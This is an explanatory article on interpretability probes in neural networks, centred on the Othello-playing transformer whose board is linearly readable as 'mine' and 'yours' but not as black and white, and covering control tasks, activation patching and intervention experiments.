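# Cases Where Neural Networks Encoded a Different Variable Than the One Researchers Probed For

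## What a probe measures and how it can name the wrong variable

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. To find out whether a network represents a concept, such as whether a noun is singular or which squares of a game board hold a piece, researchers often train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the concept from the intermediate numbers. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, they usually conclude that the network encodes the concept.

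Sometimes a network encodes a variable closely related to the one researchers probed for. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello. Simple probes for black and white discs did badly on this network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and simple probes then did almost perfectly. Researchers have found comparable mismatches in language models, image classifiers and a network that solves mazes. How such a mismatch arises depends on what a probe computes and what inputs it uses.

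### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, so anything the network represents about a particular input must be in the numbers that change with it, called activations.

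Many of the networks that researchers probe are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, parts of words or, in a game, single moves) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This is the residual stream, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe for lay readers as the model's running state for that token. Every layer adds its output to the vector:

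vector after a layer = vector before it + the layer's output

At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel. The vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Information that one layer adds stays in the vector until another layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. Researchers care so much about weighted sums because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the vector, so the next layer can pick up any variable that a weighted sum recovers in a single step.

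### Linear and nonlinear probes

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many labeled inputs and record the activations at one layer. They then adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the probe's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, they score the probe on held-out inputs.

A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the vector of activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Multiplying a row by x, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for that answer. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the probe predicts whether a noun is singular or plural, and x = (2, −1, 0.5). If the row for "singular" is (1, 0, 2), its score is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the row for "plural" is (0, 1, 4), its score is 0 − 1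 + 2 = 1. Softmax then gives e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, for singular and 0.12 for plural. When the label is a quantity such as a temperature, the probe has no softmax and outputs a single weighted sum.

A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, which lets it learn labels that a linear probe cannot. The usual form is softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For example, suppose two activations, a and b, are each either +1 or −1, and the label is whether they agree. For any weighted sum ua + vb + c, the scores of the two agreeing cases add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two disagreeing cases. The sum therefore cannot be positive for both agreeing cases and negative for both disagreeing ones, so a linear probe fails. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units, because ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 when a and b agree and 0 when they do not. But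 the probe makes this comparison itself, so the network may never have compared a with b.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. To measure how much of a probe's success came from its own learning, they also trained it on a control task with no linguistic content. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

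On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 points on the control, where accuracy reflects memorising.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "probe" for linear classifiers fitted to the layers of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers. It also showed that random, untrained layers could cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so good decoding need not reflect anything the network has learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice itself to 2015 studies of word vectors and reviews the early objections: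 researchers had no agreed baseline, their results depended on the choice of probe, and a correlation between activations and a property did not show that the network relied on the property.

### The labels set the question

Belinkov's review also objects that researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe for it. Of the review's objections, this one bears most directly on wrongly named variables. Alain and Bengio described probing as asking whether a part of the model contains information about some factor, and the labels specify that factor. Training searches for the weights that best predict those labels, so a probe with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" can output nothing else, and its output can't show that a different property would be a better description.

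A low score can therefore mean that the network lacks the variable, holds it in a form that this kind of probe cannot use, or holds a different variable that serves the same purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing. A high score is also ambiguous, because a probe will use anything in the activations that predicts the labels, even if it is not the variable the researchers meant to measure.

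### Three kinds of mismatch

The network may hold a recoding of the probed variable, meaning a variable that determines the probed one when combined with something else the network holds. For example, a passenger facing forwards on a north–south train line might note whether each station building is on the left or the right. "Left" alone doesn't indicate whether a building is east or west of the track, but "left" and the direction of travel together do, because left is west on a northbound train and east on a southbound one. This is the agree-or-disagree problem again, so if a network had one activation for left or right and another for northbound or southbound, a linear probe for east or west would fail and a nonlinear probe would succeed. A linear probe for left or right would also succeed, and its label would match the variable the network holds.

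In other cases the labels name the right quantity but the probe has the wrong form. The hour hand of a clock encodes the hour as a position on a circle. A probe that outputs one weighted sum of the tip's horizontal and vertical coordinates measures how far the tip lies along some straight line. That distance rises over half the dial and falls over the other half, so it can't increase steadily from one to twelve. A linear probe with a separate output for each of the twelve hours would read the clock without error, since each hour's score can peak where the hand points at that hour. Strictly speaking, the hand's position is also a recoding of the hour, but it is useful to treat this case separately because the researcher can fix the problem by changing the probe's form, without having to think of a new variable.

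Finally, the probe may rely on a proxy, a variable that correlates with the probed one in the data but diverges from it elsewhere. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a probe predicts the grammatical category of words with 85% accuracy, and the researcher concludes that the model encodes grammatical categories. But many words occur almost always in one category, so the probe may be relying on the identity of each word instead.

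A recoding determines the probed variable on every input, while a proxy matches it only on some. Ordinary test data usually contain the same correlations as the training data, so they do not separate the two, and two equally accurate probes can measure different things. Control tasks do not separate them either, because they detect probes that memorise, and a probe can read a proxy that the network already encodes linearly without memorising anything.

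### Decodable and used

If the labels are right, the probe is linear and it isn't detecting a proxy, then the variable is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The network still may not use the variable, meaning that the variable may have no causal effect on the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the correct answer from a model's last layer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model had just given the wrong one. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a syntax probe scored 1.000 on a 14-billion-parameter model whose own answers scored 0.792.

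Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap in a single probe, which predicts from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a factual statement is true. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Only 12 of the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction were also among the 100 to which the model's own True/False answer was most sensitive.

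They then removed features and measured how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features from the overlap flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%. Part of the difference is expected, because the overlapping features had been selected for their estimated influence on the answer. The 6% result is more informative because it shows that the probe's weights were better than chance at finding what the model used, but not by much.

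Removing features is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations in the middle of a run, which tests whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers can also remove the direction that a probe reads. In the noun example, the choice between singular and plural depends on the difference between the two rows of weights, w = (1, −1, −2). Subtracting (x·w/‖w‖²)w from x removes the part of x that lies along w and leaves about (1.67, −0.67, 1.17). Both scores now equal 4, so the probe gives even odds. If the network's own output also gets worse, that is evidence that the network was using the information. If the output stays the same, the evidence is weaker, because the network may also hold the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

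Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with activations from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations at a chosen place with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activations carry something that distinguishes the two prompts and that the network uses. To test a probe's finding, researchers copy only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction.

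Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore it, and copying in the reverse direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. The results can differ when an output requires two components together, because corrupting either one breaks the output even though restoring only one does not recover it.

Researchers can still name the wrong variable after a clean patching result, because patching tests only the differences between the two prompts. The Louvre and the Colosseum differ in city, country and much else, and activations that change "Rome" to "Paris" could encode any of these differences. To tell city from country, a researcher would need two landmarks in different cities of the same country, and would first have to suspect that the distinction mattered.

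## Changing the probe's labels in an Othello-playing network

In the Othello network, the important distinction was between a disc's colour and its owner, "mine" or "yours". Knowing the owner tells you the colour only if you also know whose turn it is.

### The game and the network

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on an 8 × 8 board. Two black and two white discs fill the centre squares at the start, and black moves first. The player to move must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of their own. The player then turns over every trapped disc to their own colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves, and the player with more discs wins.

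A disc never leaves the board, so the list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. Colours are harder to work out because a disc can change colour many times and a move can flip discs on the far side of the board.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input did not specify which player made each move, that the squares form a grid, or that discs exist. The network trained on 20 million synthetic games in which both sides chose legal moves at random, so it learned to predict which moves are legal, not which are good.

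On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) instead measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, and found that it rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58.

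### Probing for black, white and empty

A network that predicts legal moves in unfamiliar games probably carries some information about the board. Li and colleagues looked for it by training probes to label each square black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. The linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on a copy of the network with random weights. Training the network therefore seemed to have added little information that a linear probe could extract.

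Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate that fell from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7. On the random network, it never fell below 25%. Li and colleagues also used these probes to edit the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. They concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

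The random network was a sensible control because its activations preserve much of the move list. If the probe's hidden layer could work out the board from the moves alone, it should have done so there too. But the control could not rule out that training had produced two linearly encoded variables, which the probe then combined. A random network contains no such variables, so a probe that combines them would fail on it as badly as a probe for a nonlinear code.

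### Probing for mine, yours and empty

Nanda and colleagues probed the same trained network with different labels. When black was to move, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and they did the reverse when white was to move. Empty squares stayed "empty". On 1,000 held-out games, a linear probe with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while a linear probe with the old labels never exceeded 75.0%.

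| After layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These figures come from Nanda and colleagues, but the last column is shifted by one layer because their published black/white rows seem to start before layer 1 and their mine/yours row after it. The shift is based on *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a replication in which Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own eight-layer network. Their linear probes for mine/yours reached 90.8% accuracy after layer 1 and 99.5% after layer 8. With the black/white labels, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.8%.

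With the layers lined up this way, the linear probe for mine and yours beats even the nonlinear probe for black and white at every layer. Its accuracy rises steadily with depth, as expected if each layer corrects more of the board. The linear black/white probe's accuracy is flat from layer 1 onwards, so anyone who relied on it would have missed most of what the later layers do.

The result doesn't depend on a large network either. Hazineh and colleagues used a linear probe to decode "mine" and "yours" from a single-layer network about as accurately as from the first layer of the larger network.

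### Why the first probe failed

The relation between the two sets of labels is a product. For an occupied square, let

- c = +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white,
- m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent,
- s = +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

Then c = m·s, as the four possible cases confirm:

| Situation | m | s | c = m·s |
|---|---|---|---|
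| Black to move, own disc | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| White to move, own disc | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Black to move, opponent's disc | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White to move, opponent's disc | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations encode m and s, each along its own direction. A disc is black when m and s agree and white when they disagree, so no weighted sum of m and s can give the right colour in all four cases.

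A weighted sum can still get three of the four cases right. For example, m + s − 1 has the wrong sign only when white is to move and the disc is the opponent's. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution, because it penalises a probe according to the probability it gave to the correct label, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the four cases are equally common, any weight on m helps in two cases and hurts in the other two. The penalty is lowest when the weights on m and s are both zero, and the probe then gives black and white even odds.

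A probe with one hidden layer avoids this problem because pairs of ReLU units can compute absolute values. Let the score for black be |m + s|, the score for white |m − s|, and the score for empty a constant 1.5, with m = 0 on an empty square. The scores for black, white and empty are then 2, 0 and 1.5 on a black disc; 0, 2 and 1.5 on a white disc; and 1, 1 and 1.5 on an empty square, so the highest score is always correct. A nonlinear probe can therefore recover colour almost perfectly even if nothing in the network encodes colour directly.

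In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier write-up of the finding, Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned this kind of combination. Nanda also ran a direct test, keeping the labels black and white but training one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Within each set s is constant, so c equals m in the first and −m in the second. If the network encodes m, both probes should succeed, and they should read the same direction with opposite signs.

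Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions were close to being negatives of each other. The black-to-move probe also worked fairly well on white's turns once Nanda swapped its answers, though less well in the corners of the board. This is stronger evidence than the high score with the "mine" and "yours" labels alone, because it explains why probing with the original labels failed. A single probe trained on all positions needs one direction for black's turns and the opposite direction for white's, and the two cancel out.

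### Where the 75% comes from

If the linear probe could not tell black from white, something else must explain its 75% accuracy. None of the Othello papers derives this figure, but a rough calculation from the game's rules comes close to it.

Each move fills one square, so after t moves 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty. The network reads at most 59 moves, and over t = 1 to 59 the average number of empty squares is 30. That is 30/64, or about 46.9% of the board. Suppose a probe recognises every empty square and guesses at random between black and white on the rest:

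expected accuracy = 46.9% + ½ × 53.1% ≈ 73.4%

The assumption about empty squares is realistic. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through layer 1, as soon as the network had gathered information from earlier moves. The random network of Li and colleagues fits the estimate even better. Its best linear probe had an error rate of 26.7%, or 73.3% accuracy. The estimate only requires layers to pass on which squares appear in the move list, which random layers can do.

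The turn can account for most of the remaining gap. The player who has just moved has added a disc and turned over at least one, so this player usually has more discs on the board. If the average lead is L, the same player was behind by about L before moving. The new disc adds 1 to the difference and each turned disc adds 2, so L = −L + 1 + 2n, where n is the average number of discs turned. This gives L = n + ½. If a move turns two discs on average, the lead is 2.5 discs. A probe that always answers with the colour of the player who has just moved then gets 1.25 more squares right than random guessing would, about 2% of the board. This strategy requires only s, which a linear probe can read, and it raises the estimate to roughly 75.4%. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached up to 79.6%, and this calculation does not explain the extra few points.

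Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached the same diagnosis by experiment. Garg summarised each game without using the network, recording whether each square had been played, by which player and how long ago. This summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Garg then trained linear probes to predict the real board from the summary, from the network's activations, or from both together.

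With the labels black, white and empty, accuracy was 76.8% from the summary alone, 74.5% from the activations and 76.7% from both, so the activations added nothing that a linear probe could use. With the labels mine, yours and empty, accuracy was 80.8% from the summary alone, 98.6% from the activations and 98.9% from both. The probe with the new labels had therefore recovered the effects of turning discs over, the hard part of following an Othello game, which the probe with the old labels had missed.

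The wrong label also lowered the accuracy of Garg's nonlinear probes. Trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, they reached 89.2% accuracy for black and white and 98.5% for mine and yours. A hidden layer can learn to multiply m by s, but it has to learn this from each square's examples, and it learns less well when there are fewer of them.

### Why ownership suits the task

A legal move requires a line of the opponent's discs with one of the mover's own at the far end, whichever colour the mover is playing. If every disc on a board changed colour, black's legal moves would become white's. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the network has to predict moves for both players in turn, so mine and yours are the more natural categories for it. Once the activations encode m, the network can use the same computation to find the legal moves for either side. With c, it would need separate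 computations for black and white, or would have to take into account whose turn it is for every disc.

People probably think of colours first because they update a real board move by move. A black disc stays black until someone turns it over, but a program that stored the board by ownership would waste effort switching every disc between "mine" and "yours" after each ordinary move. A transformer has no stored board to relabel because, as Nanda notes, it computes the board for all points in the game in parallel, within a fixed number of layers.

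Evidence from outside the probes is also consistent with this account. A transformer gathers information from earlier tokens through attention heads, each of which draws on its own pattern of tokens. Nanda and colleagues found heads that draw only on every second move, and so only on one player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues classified the heads in their own network and put nearly all of those in layers 3 and 4 into two groups, one for moves by the player about to move and one for moves by the opponent. Unless a player has missed a turn, a head can separate the two players by counting back in twos from the latest move, without any information about which of them is black.

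### A different variable or the same one in another form

Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since labels that seem sensible to a person may not suit the model. They add that "mine" and "yours" look sensible in hindsight, given the symmetry of the game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that people can understand the format because it matches the game as a player sees it. Both readings fit the history, because people understood the format easily once someone had proposed it.

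Nanda and colleagues also question whether there is always a fact about which variable a network encodes. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between them. They could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but they could equally call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is what Newton's law divides by. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

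The gravity example is a milder mismatch than the Othello one. Squared distance alone determines distance, because distance is never negative, whereas ownership determines colour only when combined with whose turn it is. The gravity mismatch would also be harder to notice with a linear probe. For whole-number distances from 1 to 10, the best straight-line prediction of distance from squared distance accounts for 95% of the variance, so a researcher could easily report that the network encodes distance and investigate no further. In Othello, ownership alone carries almost no information about colour when both players' turns are pooled, so the linear probe failed badly enough for people to ask why.

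There is also some reason to prefer describing the network in terms of ownership, because a later layer can obtain m with a single weighted sum but would need further computation to obtain c. In that sense the network encodes ownership, and colour is a recoding that someone outside the network can derive. Li and colleagues correctly found that colour is not linearly readable from these activations, but they wrongly inferred that the board is not linearly readable.

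*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later looked for other versions of the board in the same network. A probe scored 99.4% after layer 5. A new probe, trained on what remained after removing the directions the first one used, scored 33%, the rate of random guessing among three answers. This suggests that the network has no second linear copy of the board at that layer. The 33% is a little odd, because a probe that always answered "empty" would score about 47% on ordinary positions. Either the test weighted the three answers equally or the second probe had not trained well.

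The labels mine, yours and empty may not fully describe how the network organises the board. A standard linear probe learns 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares, without relating one square to another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that must build every direction from shared vectors, one for the square and one for its state. It matched the standard probe's 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Compressing the standard probe to about the same size with a generic method reduced its accuracy to 85%.

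The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. When Lee and colleagues matched squares by vector similarity, about 60% of the closest matches were neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes trained without the network's activations. The 192 directions may therefore each capture part of a more structured code. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's linear directions can be factored into separate square and state vectors, not that the network itself builds the board from them.

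## Intervening on the Othello network

The linear probes decoded "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the Othello network's activations, but a decodable variable may have no effect on the output. To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, researchers edited the activations to change a disc, leaving the input list of moves the same. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

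### Editing the activations with a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind with their nonlinear probes for black, white and empty. The edit reverses the training of a probe: it holds the probe's weights fixed and adjusts the activations until the probe outputs the desired label. To turn a white disc black, they would:

1. run the network on the game so far, up to the end of layer 4, and take the vector x for the latest move;
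2. apply the probe to x and compute a loss L, which is large when the probe gives "black" a low probability for that square;
3. move x a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the distance, and repeat this several times;
4. pass the edited vector through the next layer, edit the result in the same way, and continue to the end of layer 8.

One edit isn't enough because each layer also draws on the vectors for earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the disc kept its new colour only after further edits at later layers. The starting layer also matters, because the first few layers don't yet represent the board reliably and an edit near the end leaves too few layers to compute new moves from the changed board.

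Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For an edited board with N legal moves, they counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top N moves and any legal moves missing from them. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for its unedited predictions. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no training game could have contained them.

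They also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. With few exceptions, the squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal.

### Adding a single vector

A linear probe gives a direction for each state of each square, so Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board without computing gradients. To make a disc "mine", they replaced the activation x with x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square and α sets the strength of the edit. To erase a disc, they used the direction for "empty". They added the vector at every layer because editing only a few layers did not change the predictions enough. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers undo the edit.

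The table gives the average number of errors on their 1,000 test positions.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient edits with nonlinear probe | Vector addition with linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both lists contain N moves, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors means one wrong move in every 20 positions. Over 1,000 flips, the gradient method made about 60 mistakes and vector addition about 50, a difference too small to favour either method. The gap is much wider for erasing, where the gradient method made about 55 mistakes and vector addition about 10. But "empty" is a label in both schemes, so this gap is not evidence about whether the network encodes colour or ownership.

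### Why the edits did not settle the labels

One team edited colours and the other edited ownership, and both got the legal moves they expected. Both edits could work because each test takes place at one point in a game, so the player to move is fixed. If black is to move, for example, turning a white disc black also changes it from "yours" to "mine". In the relation c = m·s, holding the turn s fixed means that any change to the colour c also changes the owner m. The two descriptions therefore predict the same legal moves after every such edit, and error counts cannot be used to choose between them.

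The gradient method works even if researchers haven't thought of ownership, because its steps change whatever the probe relies on. If the nonlinear probe works out colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is, a step towards "black" can work by changing the ownership. Li and colleagues could therefore intervene successfully while wrongly believing that the board was not linearly readable. Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones.

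Vector addition provides some evidence that the network encodes ownership, because it uses the same direction for "mine" whether black or white is to move. If the network encoded only colour, an edit would need opposite directions on alternate turns. The error rate of vector addition does not provide such evidence.

A sharper test is to change whose turn it is and leave the discs alone. If the network stored colours and combined them with the turn only when choosing moves, changing the turn would produce the other player's legal moves without any change to the stored board. If the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, the stored owner of every disc has to be switched before the network can produce those moves.

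Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tried this on a newly trained network of the same design. A linear probe identified the colour to move with over 99% accuracy, and Baldwin added the probe's "black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position where white was to move. The mine/yours board did not change at once, but most of the discs switched owner over the middle layers. The network then predicted black's legal moves and two illegal ones, which came from errors in the rebuilt board. An edit after layer 3, in a more complex position, also produced a mostly coherent new board.

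This fits a network that uses the turn to work out ownership. It is also direct evidence that the activations contain both variables a nonlinear probe would need to compute colour. However, the edited direction may encode whether the move number is odd or even rather than whose turn it is, because black plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones until a player misses a turn.

### Side effects and whole-board edits

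The directions for different squares overlap, so an edit can change squares other than its target. When Baldwin turned a disc on A1 black, the disc on B2 also turned black, and the network gave a low probability to B4, a move that should have stayed legal. The output was correct for the board the network then represented, but not for the one Baldwin intended. Baldwin could not tell whether the network itself mixes the two squares or whether the probe had learned to use B2 as a weak proxy for A1.

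Baldwin replaced the whole board at once to avoid such spillover. The probe turns 512 activations into 192 scores. Its pseudo-inverse approximately reverses this, turning a chosen set of scores into a vector of activations. Baldwin computed this vector for a board from a different game and overwrote the residual stream with it. This erased anything in the old vector that the board scores did not capture.

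The network still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Across roughly 28,000 trials, substituting the vector worked best after layers 4 and 5, even though the probe was most accurate at layer 6. After a substitution at an earlier layer, the remaining layers mostly restored the original board from the vectors for previous moves. At later layers, the new vector lacked other information that the network needed to choose a move.

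Baldwin also created a variable whose role in the games was known. In a second set of training games, each player preferred moves near one corner of the board 80% of the time. A probe on a network trained on these games could identify the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. But a probe on the original network, which was trained without biased players, reached 93%, because discs accumulate near the preferred corner and the probe can infer the corner from the board position.

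Edits along the bias direction worked poorly. With repeated edits over several layers, Baldwin could move the network's first choice from the top left to the top right, but could not move it to the opposite corner. The edits also disturbed the network's representation of the board, which later layers then restored. A probe can therefore be 99% accurate and still be a poor tool for controlling the variable it was trained to predict, especially when other variables predict the same label almost as well.

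### Variables beyond the board

Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. The current board does not show this, because a disc flipped on the latest move looks the same as one flipped ten moves ago. Their linear probe for flipped discs reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100 in the later layers, which means it found most of the flipped discs and raised few false alarms.

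Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc that a move turned over should make the network predict moves as if the disc had not turned over. This edit reduced the average error by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486, compared with a 96% reduction for flipping a disc with the "mine" and "yours" directions. All the discs that a move turns over end up with the same owner, so the "flipped" direction probably overlaps with an ownership direction, and this overlap may account for part of the effect.

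The feature is surprising because it resembles one step in updating a board move by move. That process can take up to 59 steps in sequence, more than a network with eight layers can carry out.

The network computes whether a square is empty in a simpler way. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about each earlier move into the current vector. Nanda and colleagues compared what the heads write for a move with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so the "empty" direction roughly encodes that no one has played on the square. Of the eight heads in this layer, two draw only on the moves of the player about to move, and three draw only on the opponent's.

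### Late in the game

If the network predicted moves only by computing the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which the linear probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's output step to each layer and found the first one at which the top-ranked moves were all legal.

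From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared in the network before the board state did, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The effect remained when the test required only 90% of the board to be correct, and when it checked only the squares that made each move legal.

The network still uses the board in the second half of the game. On 1,000 positions from that half, flipping or erasing discs by vector addition gave an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. A shortcut may also work late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move. The network might then do well by combining "empty" with a few facts about the neighbouring squares. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms run side by side, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine with the board.

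The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. The network may fail to compute these board states correctly, or it may have learned not to compute them because shortcuts are good enough. Nobody has determined which explanation is correct.

### Rule violations

Cao and colleagues tested whether the network's activations also indicate that a move is illegal. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another, which also had to identify why a move was illegal, reached 78%. There were three possible reasons: the square was occupied, the move trapped no discs, or the move would have been legal only for the other player.

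Moves to occupied squares were the hardest to identify, although whether a square is empty is the easiest part of the board state to decode. One likely reason is that the square holds a disc after the move whether or not it was occupied before, so the probe needs information about the earlier board.

The network trained only on legal games, so these probes could be detecting that illegal moves are unfamiliar, even if the network represents no rules. But unfamiliarity alone would not easily explain how the probes distinguish the three kinds of violation. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that uses no labels, based on how far the activations move from one turn to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. They did not test whether the network uses any of this information, so their results show only that violations can be decoded from its activations.

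### How unique the board representation is

A successful edit doesn't rule out a second copy of the board elsewhere in the network's activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested for such a copy by removing the directions a probe used, and the probe's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 33%. A probe's answer depends only on the differences between its scores for mine, yours and empty, so the test needed to remove only two directions per square.

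Even allowing for the doubts about the 33% figure, the drop is good evidence against a second linear copy of similar quality, but a weaker partial copy remains possible. The paper treats the result as confirmation that the representation is unique, which is a broader claim than the test supports. The test used one layer and a linear probe, so it could have missed a nonlinear copy. It also left the vectors for earlier moves unchanged, and later layers can use those to rebuild the board, as they did after some of the edits.

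A single copy can also have more than one correct description. Lee and colleagues factored the probe directions into shared square and state vectors, then tested both the linear probe and the factored probe by intervention. For the linear probe, they added a direction as before. For the factored probe, they swapped one state vector for another, kept the square vector, and converted the change back into activations. Both methods brought the errors close to zero, even when several squares changed at once. However, they searched for a suitable edit strength for each test position separately, which makes low errors easier to reach.

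Here too, successful edits could not show which of two descriptions was correct, because the factored probe yields almost the same directions as the linear one and both edits therefore change the activations in similar ways. Showing that the network itself builds the board from shared parts would require finding the components that write those parts and the later components that use them.

### Many local rules or one model of the board

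This network's individual neurons look more like a collection of local rules than a single procedure for following the game, which is what the common description of it as having a "world model" suggests. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron from an earlier study that pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when A4 was the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

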